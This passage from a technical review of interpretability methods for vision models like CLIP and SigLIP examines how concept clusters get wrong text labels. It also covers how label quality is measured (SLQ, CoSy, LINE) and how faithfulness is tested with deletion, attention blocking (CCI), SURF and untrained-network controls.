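
### Wrong phrases for coherent clusters

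A comparison is necessary because tidy regions also get wrong phrases. One cause is the surrounding context, which a red circle leaves visible. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP's vectors as biased towards dominant content such as large objects and irrelevant backgrounds, which would favour the rest of the picture over a circled ear.

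Context can also mislead a classifier that works on single patches. Puścian trained one to pick out the SigLIP patches that belong to vehicles. In a photograph of a cyclist, the concept that most influenced the classifier covered the rider's body, not the bicycle. He concluded that the classifier had learned "person doing a vehicle activity". His training labels may have encouraged this, since he counted every patch that overlapped a vehicle's bounding box as part of the vehicle, and the box around a bicycle in use contains much of its rider.

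Cutting out the region removes the context but can leave an image that is hard to recognise. Describe-and-Dissect, a method for naming neurons, shows image crops to a captioning model. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) found in *LINE* that the method's labels scored surprisingly low. They suspect that many crops are unrecognisable and lead the captioning model to give vague answers such as "various perched creatures".

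The bank may also lack the right phrase. LINE tests this by starting with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and having a language model propose more labels. An image generator makes five pictures for each proposed label, and LINE keeps the label whose pictures activate the neuron most. After ten rounds, LINE had chosen a label from outside the original list for 25% of the neurons on average. For one neuron, the label changed from "pool table", which was in the starting list, to "weightlifting". The starting list alone would not have revealed that "pool table" was a poor fit.

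Other methods favour phrases that fit the predicted class. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents EZPC, which learns a vector for each of several thousand phrases, starting from CLIP's text vectors. It ranks phrases by multiplying each one's strength in the image by its strength in the name of the predicted class. Suppose a seaside photograph shows rocks but no hammock. If "a hammock" has a strength of 0.2 in the image and 0.9 in the class name "sea", while "rocks" has 0.5 and 0.3, the products are 0.18 and 0.15, so "a hammock" ranks higher.

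EZPC listed "a hammock" for a photograph of the sea that contained no hammock. For the cardinal, a red bird, its phrases included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The products add up exactly to EZPC's class score, so these phrases do contribute to the score. A phrase can therefore affect EZPC's calculation without describing the picture.

Matching CLIP's outputs more closely doesn't keep unrelated phrases out of the explanations. When Ozdemir and colleagues put 100 times more weight on reproducing those outputs, EZPC's combined accuracy on familiar and new classes rose from 68.2% to 69.2%, but unrelated phrases appeared among the top concepts.

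Language models add details of their own. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 named 14 attributes of computer-generated faces. The researchers knew the true names, and most of the model's labels were close to them. However, "headphones" became "Wearing a headset with microphone", "red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick", and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". If most of the headphones in this dataset have a microphone, the first label is accurate for the examples but too narrow for headphones in general.

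Such errors may not cancel out over many images. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares human annotations of bird attributes with labels generated by CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text prompt. All three models made systematic, correlated errors, whereas flipping 40% of the labels at random produced no such pattern. Averaging removes random errors but not shared ones, and a grader built on a similar model may repeat the errors it is meant to detect.

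### Predicting which images contain the concept

A good label should have consequences that someone can check on new images. Sammani and Deligiannis tested whether their phrases help CLIP classify images. For each prediction, they took the phrases their method had given to images of the two most similar classes and added them to CLIP's class descriptions. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.93% to 70.28%.

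The phrases therefore carry information about the classes. But "long feathered ears" would help CLIP recognise spaniels just as much if the method attached it to the spaniel's muzzle instead of its ears. The researchers also left out the phrases for classes where they found that adding them introduced noise, which makes the gain look larger.

Meissen and colleagues use a more direct test, Semantic Label Quality (SLQ). A multimodal model first names a concept from examples. GPT-4.1 then receives only the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the concept, and judges whether each image fits the label. The score, SLQ-F1, combines precision (the share of images judged to fit that activate the concept) and recall (the share of activating images judged to fit). Guessing scores about 50%.

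They applied the test to concepts from three kinds of images: the computer-generated faces, tissue samples from cancer patients, and satellite photographs. These are the SLQ-F1 scores, in percent, when GPT-4.1 also wrote the labels:

| Change in the examples | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 example to 24 | 48.2 → 60.9 | 64.3 → 68.1 | 63.4 → 69.7 |
| From the most active images to the best range of activation | 64.1 → 65.0 | 63.6 → 69.9 | 65.0 → 71.2 |
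| From no contrasting images to random ones | 62.0 → 65.9 | 67.8 → 68.4 | 67.3 → 69.6 |

The second row shows the risk of naming a concept from its strongest images alone, which is common practice. For example, a concept for unusually pale tissue may be most active on empty slides, which are also pale. A model that sees only those slides is unlikely to mention tissue in its explanation.

Even the better settings left many concepts without a reliable label. For the 512 face concepts, the researchers tried two kinds of contrasting images, random photographs and generated pictures that differ only in the concept. For 281 concepts, neither kind produced a label that scored above 75%. Some of these concepts may have no short description, so the naming step isn't necessarily at fault.

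To validate SLQ itself, Meissen and colleagues returned to the 14 known attributes. The true names scored 88.2% and GPT-4.1's labels 85.2%. The true names scored below 100% because the vectors representing the attributes detect them imperfectly.

They take the small gap as a sign that the measure works. The gap also shows that a wrong label can make little difference to the measure. For example, GPT-4.1's set included "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" as the label for dark hair. Dark hair is visible only on an uncovered head, so the two often occur together.

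Meissen and colleagues work out the size of this effect. Let φ be the F1 score with which the vector detects the true concept, and let c be the share of cases in which the wrong label coincides with the true one. If the errors are independent, the wrong label scores roughly

SLQ-F1 = c × φ.

With φ = 0.95 and c = 0.9, the wrong label scores 0.855. The correct label for a weaker detector with φ = 0.855 would score the same. A low SLQ score is therefore a good reason to reject a label, but a label with a high score may still describe something that merely accompanies the concept.

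The test has another gap for concepts made of patches. Meissen and colleagues studied vectors that summarise a whole image, and the judge decides only whether the label fits some part of the image. In the example with five ear patches and three grass patches, "dog on grass" would probably get a very high SLQ score even though scatter produced the phrase, because photographs that activate the cluster strongly will tend to contain both a dog and grass. Showing the judge only the patches in the cluster would make the test stricter.

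### Drawing pictures from the label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a label by generating pictures from it, passing them through the network, and comparing the neuron's activations with those for ordinary control photographs. Its main score, AUC, is the share of all pairs of one generated and one control picture in which the generated picture has the higher activation, so a useless label should score about 0.5. For example, if two generated pictures have activations of 0.9 and 0.4 and three control pictures have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the generated picture is higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

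A second score, the mean activation difference, is the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures minus its average on the control pictures, measured in standard deviations of the control activations. It reflects how strongly the pictures activate the neuron, whereas AUC depends only on how they rank by activation.

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output neurons, whose correct label is the class name. In ResNet18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47. The mean activation difference was 6.46 for correct labels and −0.11 for random ones. CoSy's scores clearly separate correct labels from unrelated ones, but wrong labels in practice are rarely as far off as random ones.

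*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether a score drops when some of a concept's labels are removed or extra ones are added. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, neither of CoSy's scores passes all of these checks.

CoSy likely misses labels that are too narrow, because it measures whether pictures of the label activate the concept, but not whether the pictures that activate the concept fit the label. Suppose a concept responds to all dogs and its label is "cocker spaniel". Every generated picture of a spaniel activates the concept, so the AUC is close to 1, even though the label leaves out every other breed.

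Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test on real photographs. They correlated a neuron's activation on each photograph with the SigLIP similarity between that photograph and the neuron's label. The table compares LINE with CLIP-Dissect and with INVERT, which chooses labels from annotated categories. The ViT-B/16 here is an ImageNet classifier, not CLIP.

| | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
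| ViT-B/16, AUC | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16, correlation | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3, AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| DINOv3, correlation | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

For ViT-B/16, LINE leads INVERT by a wide margin in AUC but only slightly in the correlations. LINE has an advantage in the AUC test, CoSy, because it searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, which is close to what CoSy measures. It also uses the same image generator as CoSy. When LINE used a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

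All the correlations are close to zero, but the labels could still be right. Most photographs contain nothing related to a given label, and small fluctuations among them can outweigh the few that do. Still, an AUC of 0.94 is much weaker evidence of a complete description than it appears.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also erased the labelled object from photographs with an image-editing model. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. This test could show that the cluster from the beginning of this section is mixed. If its label is "feathered ears", erasing the ears should leave the three grass patches active. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture, which makes a failed test hard to interpret.

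### Checking where the phrase applies

A patch concept's label also has to match the right place in the image. Ozdemir and colleagues tested this with pointing accuracy, the share of images in which a concept's strongest location falls inside an annotated object. They tried two phrases on one species from a bird dataset, the indigo bunting. "A blue-gray body" had a pointing accuracy of 0.967, and "a red face", which the bird lacks, had 0.017. Those figures would be 58 and 1 of 60 photographs.

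The contrast is striking, but the test is easy to pass because the annotation outlines the entire bird. A map for "a blue-gray body" would pass even if it always peaked on the beak. "A red face" has no correct location in these pictures, so it can't show whether EZPC can tell one part of a bird from another. A pair of phrases such as "blue wings" and "blue head", with a separate outline for each, would test that.

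Pointing accuracy also uses only the strongest location, so it does not detect scatter. Suppose the mixed cluster is labelled "feathered ears" and its strongest patch is on the ear. It passes, whatever the other seven patches show. Two other measures penalise the three grass patches. The share of the map inside the ear would be 5/8, or 0.63. If the ear covers ten patches in total, the overlap divided by the combined area would be 5/13, or 0.38.

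Ozdemir and colleagues report similar measures, which are less impressive than the pointing score. Only about half of the activation for "a blue-gray body" fell inside the bird (0.507). The overlap for the strongest 10% of locations was 0.423. These figures come from CLIP's convolutional ResNet-50, so they don't measure how well phrases align with the patches of a vision transformer.

#### A preliminary comparison of image and text concepts

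The quality of the match between pictures and words may also depend on the subject. Puścian looked for concepts separately in SigLIP's patch features and in the features of caption words, with six concepts on each side. For photographs and their own captions, he then calculated how closely the strength of an image concept followed the strength of a text concept:

| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
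| Clothing | +0.86 |
| People | +0.36 |
| Other | +0.27 |
| Animals | −0.24 |
| Scenes | −0.35 |
| Vehicles | −0.47 |

Puścian suggests that a phrase such as "red jacket" transfers well from text to image. For vehicles, he thinks the image concepts reflect shape and texture while the text concepts reflect meaning. If so, names given to image concepts using SigLIP's text encoder should be more reliable for clothing than for vehicles.

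These are preliminary results from seminar slides. Puścian gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the correlations, and he doesn't explain how he paired the concepts. Six image concepts and six text concepts allow 36 pairings, so a negative correlation could come from pairing an image concept with the wrong text concept. The correlations also don't measure whether any particular label is correct.

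Another of his results shows that the match between images and text is easy to overestimate. Image and text vectors occupy different regions of SigLIP's space, so he rotated one set to fit the other. This raised the average cosine similarity of matching image regions and phrases from 0.02 to 0.51. After he removed the two dominant directions from the vectors, the same procedure reached only 0.21. Much of the apparent agreement probably came from something nearly all the vectors share rather than from the content of individual phrases.

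### Does scatter predict wrong labels?

No published study appears to have measured how the error rate of labels changes with scatter. Mencattini and colleagues come closest by having a language model rate SPATIAL-SAE's maps, but these ratings don't measure the accuracy of any text label.

Removing scatter would leave many errors, even if scatter does great harm. Benou and Riklin Raviv's better method misnamed 55% of object parts when given perfect outlines of them.

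A simple study would cluster CLIP's patches, compute the coherence scores, name every cluster, and check whether scattered clusters get more wrong labels. The result would be hard to interpret, because scattered clusters may also be smaller, have noisier features or contain several kinds of things. Mixed contents may cause more wrong labels than scatter does. A lorry's wheels are scattered but easy to name, while an ear and the grass touching it form one connected region that no short phrase describes well.

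An experiment can separate the two by building regions by hand, all with the same number of patches:

| | One connected region | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of content | Part of an ear | Pieces of several dogs' ears |
| Mixed content | Part of an ear and the adjoining grass | Pieces of ear, paw and fence |

If separation misleads the naming method, the top right cell should have more errors than the top left. If mixing is the problem, the errors should appear mainly in the bottom row. Varying the share of foreign patches from zero to a half would also show whether labels fail suddenly, as in the calculation with eight patches, or gradually. Each naming method needs its own test, since separation probably causes more errors for a method that uses a red circle than for one that compares patches with words one by one.

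People should judge the labels while seeing only the patches in the region, without knowing which cell the region came from. They need the option to answer that no short phrase fits, so that a mixed region doesn't count as a naming error. They should also judge some phrases taken from other regions of the same photograph. If they accept "long feathered ears" for the muzzle, their judgements are too lenient to be useful.

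Existing annotations could supply the outlines, but they need checking first. *Hide and Seek* (2026) looked for concepts in the annotated dataset Broden that a SigLIP encoder failed to recognise. When the researchers inspected the worst cases, they found wrong annotations rather than encoder failures, and they dropped 27 of the 170 concepts.

The experiment would need only about 160 regions per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from a baseline of 55% to 70%, provided that the regions come from many different photographs.

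The judges could use the same regions to test the largest-region filter. They would rate each filtered label twice, once against the patches the filter kept and once against all the cluster's patches in other photographs. A label that passes only the first check describes part of one picture rather than the concept.

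## Testing whether the concepts drive the model's output

Even a correctly labelled cluster may not have influenced CLIP's answer, so the claim that it did needs separate tests. Some researchers remove part of the image and see whether the output changes, while others leave the image unchanged and check whether the explanation is enough to predict the output.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes parts of an image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall early. An insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order, so the output should rise early. The usual score is the area under the resulting curve. Low is good for deletion and high is good for insertion. (The deletion scores from Akash and colleagues, mentioned earlier,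 run the other way because they measure the loss itself.)

For example, suppose a model classifies 70% of a set of photographs correctly, and two explanations, A and B, each divide every photograph into four parts. Removing the parts one at a time in A's order lowers accuracy to 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Removing them in B's order lowers it to 65%, 55%, 40% and 20%. The areas under the accuracy curves are 0.27 for A and 0.51 for B, so A is better at identifying the important parts.

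### CCI: blocking attention to a cluster

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which Agarwal and colleagues published in November 2025, is the method mentioned earlier that hides a photograph's seven clusters from CLIP one at a time.

CCI hides a cluster by changing the attention calculation, not the pixels. It sets the query-key scores for the hidden patches to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. If the summary token gives a weight of 0.5 to the spaniel's ears, 0.3 to the rest of the dog and 0.2 to the lawn, hiding the ears changes these weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. CCI does this in every layer, so no other vector receives information from the hidden patches.

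The importance of cluster k is the fall in cosine similarity between the image and the text,

Δsₖ = s − sₖ,

where s is the original similarity and sₖ is the similarity with the cluster hidden. To draw a heatmap, CCI divides each fall by the sum of all seven and shades each cluster by the result.

Dividing by the sum of the falls can give misleading weights, because hiding a distracting region can raise the similarity and make its fall negative. If three clusters have falls of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.05, the sum is −0.01 and the weights are −3, −1 and 5. The cluster that weakened the match most then looks the most important. Nothing in the formula prevents this, so it is safer to report the falls themselves.

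#### The ImageNet scores

To compare CCI with other heatmap methods, Agarwal and colleagues rank the pixels of each image by importance. In the deletion test, they replace the top-ranked pixels with random noise, about 0.5% at a time for 100 steps, until they have altered half the image. In the insertion test, they reveal the pixels on a blank canvas. These are the scores for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, based on how often its first choice is correct:

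| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.383 | 0.249 |

Grad-ECLIP, the strongest competitor on deletion, computes its heatmap from gradients. CLIP classifies about 68% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, so a deletion score of 0.181 is a large drop. CCI's lead was bigger in finding the image that matches a caption. On the COCO dataset, CCI's deletion score for ranking the right image in the top five was 0.106, compared with 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP.

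These results are good evidence that CCI ranks regions well, but weaker evidence that k-means found the right regions. CCI measures each region's effect on CLIP before ranking it, so it might also do well with seven regions unrelated to CLIP's features. Running the same procedure on a plain division into seven blocks would show how much the clusters contribute.

#### Regions that can replace each other

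Hiding one cluster at a time can also miss causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical foundations, discusses this problem as overdetermination, in which several pathways may each be sufficient to produce the same output. For example, if CLIP can recognise a spaniel from either the ears or the muzzle, hiding one changes little because the other remains. Both clusters then get an importance near zero, although hiding them together would ruin the prediction. Testing pairs of clusters would reveal this, and seven clusters have only 21 pairs.

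Scattered clusters make the problem more likely. If k-means splits the patches of one ear between two clusters in a speckled pattern, hiding either cluster leaves half of the ear visible. CLIP may still recognise the ear, so neither cluster seems to matter. A scattered cluster can therefore score low because it is badly drawn, even if CLIP uses the feature it shows.

### A check against changed backgrounds

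Agarwal and colleagues also use CCI to measure how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes. They compute a heatmap for the wrong class that CLIP chose and check whether it overlaps more with the object or with the background. By this method, the background explains only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet. Confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, account for 46.6%.

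Another of their experiments provides a check on such figures. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 different backgrounds, producing 33,000 pictures. ViT-B/16's accuracy on these was 52.2%, about 24 points lower than on the originals. About half of the errors (24 of 48 points) therefore appeared only after the background changed, but CCI attributes 15.6% of the errors to the background.

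The editing model may have damaged some of the objects, which would account for part of the gap. But CCI can also give the wrong answer because it measures a fall in one raw score. Suppose a spaniel on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea lion" and 0.29 to "spaniel". The table shows what happens when CCI hides each region:

| Hidden region | "sea lion" | "spaniel" | CLIP's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
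| None | 0.30 | 0.29 | Sea lion |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.17 | Sea lion |
| Beach | 0.27 | 0.28 | Spaniel |

Hiding the dog lowers the "sea lion" score by 0.10, while hiding the beach lowers it by only 0.03. CCI would attribute the mistake to the dog, but only hiding the beach corrects it. As with the two spaniel breeds earlier, CLIP's choice depends on the difference between the scores, so measuring the change in that difference would be better.

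### Blurring named concepts one by one

Sammani and Deligiannis ran deletion and insertion tests on their own clusters a year earlier. Their method finds up to five concepts in an image and ranks them by multiplying two CLIP similarities, the image's similarity to the marked region and its similarity to the region's phrase. The deletion test blurs the regions in that order. They chose blurring because zeroing out a region can change the score merely by making the picture unlike the training data.

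After each step, they record the similarity to the predicted class, multiplied by 2.5. A second version of each test records accuracy instead. The numbers come from a different scale and a different procedure from CCI's, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful:

| Method | Deletion, similarity | Deletion, accuracy | Insertion, similarity | Insertion, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 2.42 | 1.56 | 3.12 | 1.78 |
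| PCA | 2.46 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 1.85 |
| Feature Maps | 2.92 | 2.28 | 3.11 | 1.23 |
| MM-CBM | 3.15 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 1.01 |
| MM-ProtoSim | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.36 | 0.94 |

Sammani and Deligiannis adapted the three baselines from earlier work. MM-CBM and MM-ProtoSim are new classifiers trained on CLIP's features, and they use the phrases as an intermediate step. Feature Maps shows where individual numbers in the patch features are large and uses a trained network to name them.

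K-means has the best deletion scores. MM-CBM ranks first on insertion when measured by similarity, but second-last when measured by accuracy. Its regions evidently raise the predicted class's score but do little to make it CLIP's top-scoring class, perhaps because they also raise the scores of other classes. Accuracy is the more relevant measure if the explanation is meant to account for CLIP's prediction.

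The comparison was not very demanding, however. Sammani and Deligiannis point out that a newly trained classifier shows what it has learned itself, not how CLIP produces its output. The regions that matter to MM-CBM may not matter to CLIP, so MM-CBM should be easy to beat in a test of CLIP's output.

The size of the regions may also affect the deletion scores. K-means divides all the patches of the main object among its clusters, so blurring every cluster blurs the whole object. Feature Maps keeps only locations with at least 90% of the maximum strength, which may cover much less. A method that blurs more of the picture at each step will tend to score better even if its regions are no better chosen. Comparing each method with random regions of the same sizes would correct for this.

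### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons.

Nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. ACE paints the region grey, MCD has a model fill it in, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilds the feature. Each method can leave some of the concept behind or disturb another concept. For example, blurring a dog's brown ear preserves its colour and position. Painting the ear grey removes the colour but keeps the outline, and the grey patch may resemble part of another object. Ideally, the test would average the model's output over everything that could plausibly have been there, but this takes a lot of computation.

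The altered input may also be unlike anything the model has seen. A complex network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so its score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the ear is missing. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers deliberately changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, so that explanations no longer revealed the undesirable features the model relied on for realistic ones.

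#### How far attention blocking helps

CCI leaves the gap empty, which largely avoids the question of what to put there. It also blocks attention to the region in every layer, because if it blocked it only in the last layer, the neck patches would already have picked up information about the ear in earlier ones.

Removing the ear patches also changes the features of other concepts, such as the neck, whose patches normally use information from the ear. The fall in similarity therefore reflects both the loss of the ear and changes in the features of the rest of the dog. The remaining patches also keep their position vectors, so the positions missing from the grid could in principle still reveal the ear's shape.

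Agarwal and colleagues argue that blocking attention preserves the input distribution. It does leave the pixels unchanged, but inside the encoder the summary token receives information from an incomplete grid of patches, which did not happen in CLIP's training. Hiding random sets of patches, as large as the real clusters, would test whether this matters. If the similarity falls as much as it does when the ears are hidden, the fall is caused by patches being missing, regardless of what they show.

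The ImageNet scores don't benefit from attention blocking, because CCI uses it only to rank the regions. The deletion test then replaces pixels with noise, and both of Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply fully to that step.

Attention blocking also tests the region rather than the concept, because CCI hides the region from the first layer onwards, while the clusters come from CLIP's final patch features. A good score supports the effect claim for a part of the picture but adds little to the unit claim, as with the loop drawn by hand around the spaniel's ears.

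Rejecting every deletion test still seems too strict, because noise, blurring and attention blocking disturb the model in different ways. If the ears rank as the most important region under all three, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. If the rankings differ, they depend on the method of removal and are not reliable.

### SURF: predicting the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), is the surrogate comparison from the first section. It leaves the image unchanged and computes an output from the explanation alone.

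The calculation has to be simple enough for a reader to follow from the explanation to the answer. Earlier measures did not meet this condition. ICE's measure uses the concepts to rebuild the model's feature, and the model then computes the output from it. The measure from ConceptSHAP, a method that looks for concepts sufficient to preserve accuracy, trains an additional network with about a million parameters, so a good score may be due to that network. Neither measure uses the importance that the explanation assigns to each concept, so false importances don't lower the score.

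SURF multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance for a class and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the strength of the k-th concept for class i, αᵢₖ is its importance, and ŷᵢ is the predicted logit. (Logits are the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.) If "ears" has a strength of 2 and an importance of 0.4 for the class "spaniel", and "muzzle" has a strength of 1 and an importance of 0.2, the predicted logit is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Nothing in the formula needs training.

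SURF then measures two errors over all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the logits. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model's logits for "spaniel" and "beagle" are (2, 0) and the explanation gives (1, 0). Both favour the spaniel, so the explanation would pass a test that only compares the predicted classes. But the mean logit error is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The model's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, while the explanation's are 0.73 and 0.27, so the explanation is less confident than the model, with a mean probability error of (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15.

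Either error can be small when the other is large. If the explanation gave (3, 1), the probabilities would be exactly right, since they depend only on the difference between the logits, but the logit error would be 1. With 101 classes, an error of 5 in the winning class's logit adds only about 0.05 to the average logit error, but it could change the probabilities greatly.

#### Random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja checked the measures by giving them explanations of known quality. They used a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on photographs of 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation uses the weights of the network's own last layer as concepts and importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should report larger errors as the explanation gets worse. These are the probability errors:

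| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF works as it should. ICE's measure can't detect false importances. ConceptSHAP's measure gives the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one, probably because its extra network learned to extract the answer from the random concepts.

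The check also confirms that agreement on the class is a poor test. With random importances, SURF's formula still picked the same class as the model for 97.5% of the images, despite a probability error of 0.862.

However, the check favored SURF, because SURF's formula has the same form as the last layer and the perfect explanation must therefore score zero by algebra. The check shows that the two older measures have serious faults, but it is a weaker test of SURF.

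#### The benchmark

With the same ResNet-50, Kumar and Ahuja compared seven methods, most of which appeared in the section on decomposition. Each had five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
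| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The paper concludes that none of these methods is faithful. Even the SAE moves about a fifth of the total probability to the wrong classes, and CRAFT's error is almost the same as the 0.883 error for random concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many methods do badly because they learn the concepts of a class only from images of that class. The concepts for "spaniel" then also have to explain why a photograph of a piano gets a low spaniel score, although it is unlike any image they were learned from. Sammani and Deligiannis also find separate clusters for each class, so their method might have the same weakness.

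CRAFT's explanations picked the same class as the model 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random concepts, so they clearly contain information about the model's choice. CRAFT's error may be high partly because its importances are on the wrong scale. In the example with logits (2, 0) and (1, 0), doubling every importance would make the explanation perfect. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept, and they don't necessarily add up to a logit. Allowing each method one scaling factor would show how much of its error is due to scale. Scale can't be the whole problem, because CRAFT's ranking of the 101 classes is also almost uncorrelated with the model's (a correlation of 0.07).

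Kumar and Ahuja calculated the concept importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the network's own class weights, to fit SURF's formula. The gap between these two methods and CRAFT therefore partly reflects how the importances were obtained, not only the quality of the concepts.

The benchmark shows that deletion tests and SURF can rank methods differently. Grobrügge and colleagues found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD in a deletion test. HU-MCD also scores better on SURF when both methods use few concepts, but MCD scores better when they use more.

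#### What the benchmark leaves out

SURF applies only to a model's last layer, where a weighted sum leads directly to the output. This excludes most of the concepts studied in this line of research. CLIP's final patch features don't enter its output, and patch features from earlier layers affect it only through attention and other non-linear steps.

The main benchmark also uses a convolutional network. In the same test on two other convolutional networks, SAEs again had the lowest probability error, but their error was much larger on VGG11 (0.567) than on InceptionV3 (0.226).

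The only transformer in the study, a ViT-B/16, estimates people's ages from photographs. The SAE's explanation differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The model's estimates differ from people's actual ages by 5.14 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja could not test the other methods on this task because, for instance, ICE and CRAFT can't handle negative feature values and ConceptSHAP works only for classification.

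Plain k-means is missing as well. In SURF's formula, one could set a cluster's strength to 1 if a feature belongs to it and 0 otherwise, but then two images of spaniels in the same cluster would always get the same predicted logits. K-means would probably do worse than an SAE for this reason, but only a test could show by how much.

### An untrained network as a control

Random concepts test the measure. To test the method that produces the explanations, one can apply it to a network that has learned nothing.

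The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

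Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. The paper cites studies in which heatmaps still looked plausible after researchers randomised a network's weights, and in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the features of a language model with random weights to tell positive from negative film reviews, with some success. This was possible because the words of the reviews already contained the information and the random network preserved it.

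The same mistake is easy to make with patch features. Even if the matrix that turns a patch's colour values into its starting vector is random, patches with similar colours tend to get similar vectors. K-means on an untrained encoder's features would therefore probably separate a brown dog from a green lawn, and the map might look coherent. A tidy region is evidence about what CLIP learned only if it is better than the regions an untrained encoder would produce.

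The paper recommends running the full analysis on copies of the network with random weights and comparing the results. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, since the probability that the trained network scores higher than all of them by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. Randomising only part of the network, such as CLIP's last block, would show which clusters depend on what that part learned.

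Deletion scores from a trained and an untrained CLIP aren't directly comparable. An untrained CLIP would pick the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes about 0.1% of the time. Hiding regions could hardly lower that accuracy, so its deletion score would be about 0.001, which looks far better than CCI's 0.181. A fairer test would take the regions from the untrained encoder but measure their effect on the trained one. CCI would hide each region from the trained CLIP, rank the regions by how much the similarity fell, and run the usual deletion test. If the score were still close to 0.181, CLIP's learned features would have contributed little to the choice of regions.

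### Why the phrase can still be wrong

None of these tests checks the text explanations. CCI doesn't label its clusters with phrases, and the only words it uses are those of the class or caption whose similarity it tracks. SURF's formula includes strengths and importances but no words, so renaming a concept from "ears" to "wheels" would not change the score.

In Sammani and Deligiannis's tests, the phrases help determine the order in which regions are blurred. Swapping the phrases for the ears and the muzzle might change that order, but not what each blur removes. If the swap leaves the order unchanged, the score stays the same.

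When a cluster is scattered, a successful deletion test can make a wrong phrase more convincing. The cluster from the previous section had five patches on an ear and three on the grass, and its phrase was "dog on grass". Suppose that hiding all eight patches lowers the similarity to "cocker spaniel" by 0.04. A reader would conclude that CLIP used the grass to recognise the dog. The next step should be to hide the ear patches and the grass patches separately. If hiding the ear alone lowers the similarity by 0.04 and hiding the grass alone doesn't change it, the effect is real, but the phrase gives the wrong reason for it.

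## What people can do with the explanations

A reader who sees "dog on grass" beside a shaded region, and learns that hiding the region lowers CLIP's score, will draw conclusions about CLIP. Only experiments with people can show whether those conclusions tend to be right. These experiments measure whether people recognise a concept, can use it to predict the model's answers, and accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Someone may recognise a spaniel's ears in a concept map but be unable to predict what CLIP would call a setter with similar ears. They may also accept CLIP's wrong answer of "cocker spaniel" for a springer spaniel because the ears look convincing.

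### Recognising a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues had 30 people test the concepts from ACE, which clusters pieces of images. Each question showed six pieces, and participants had to find the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts.

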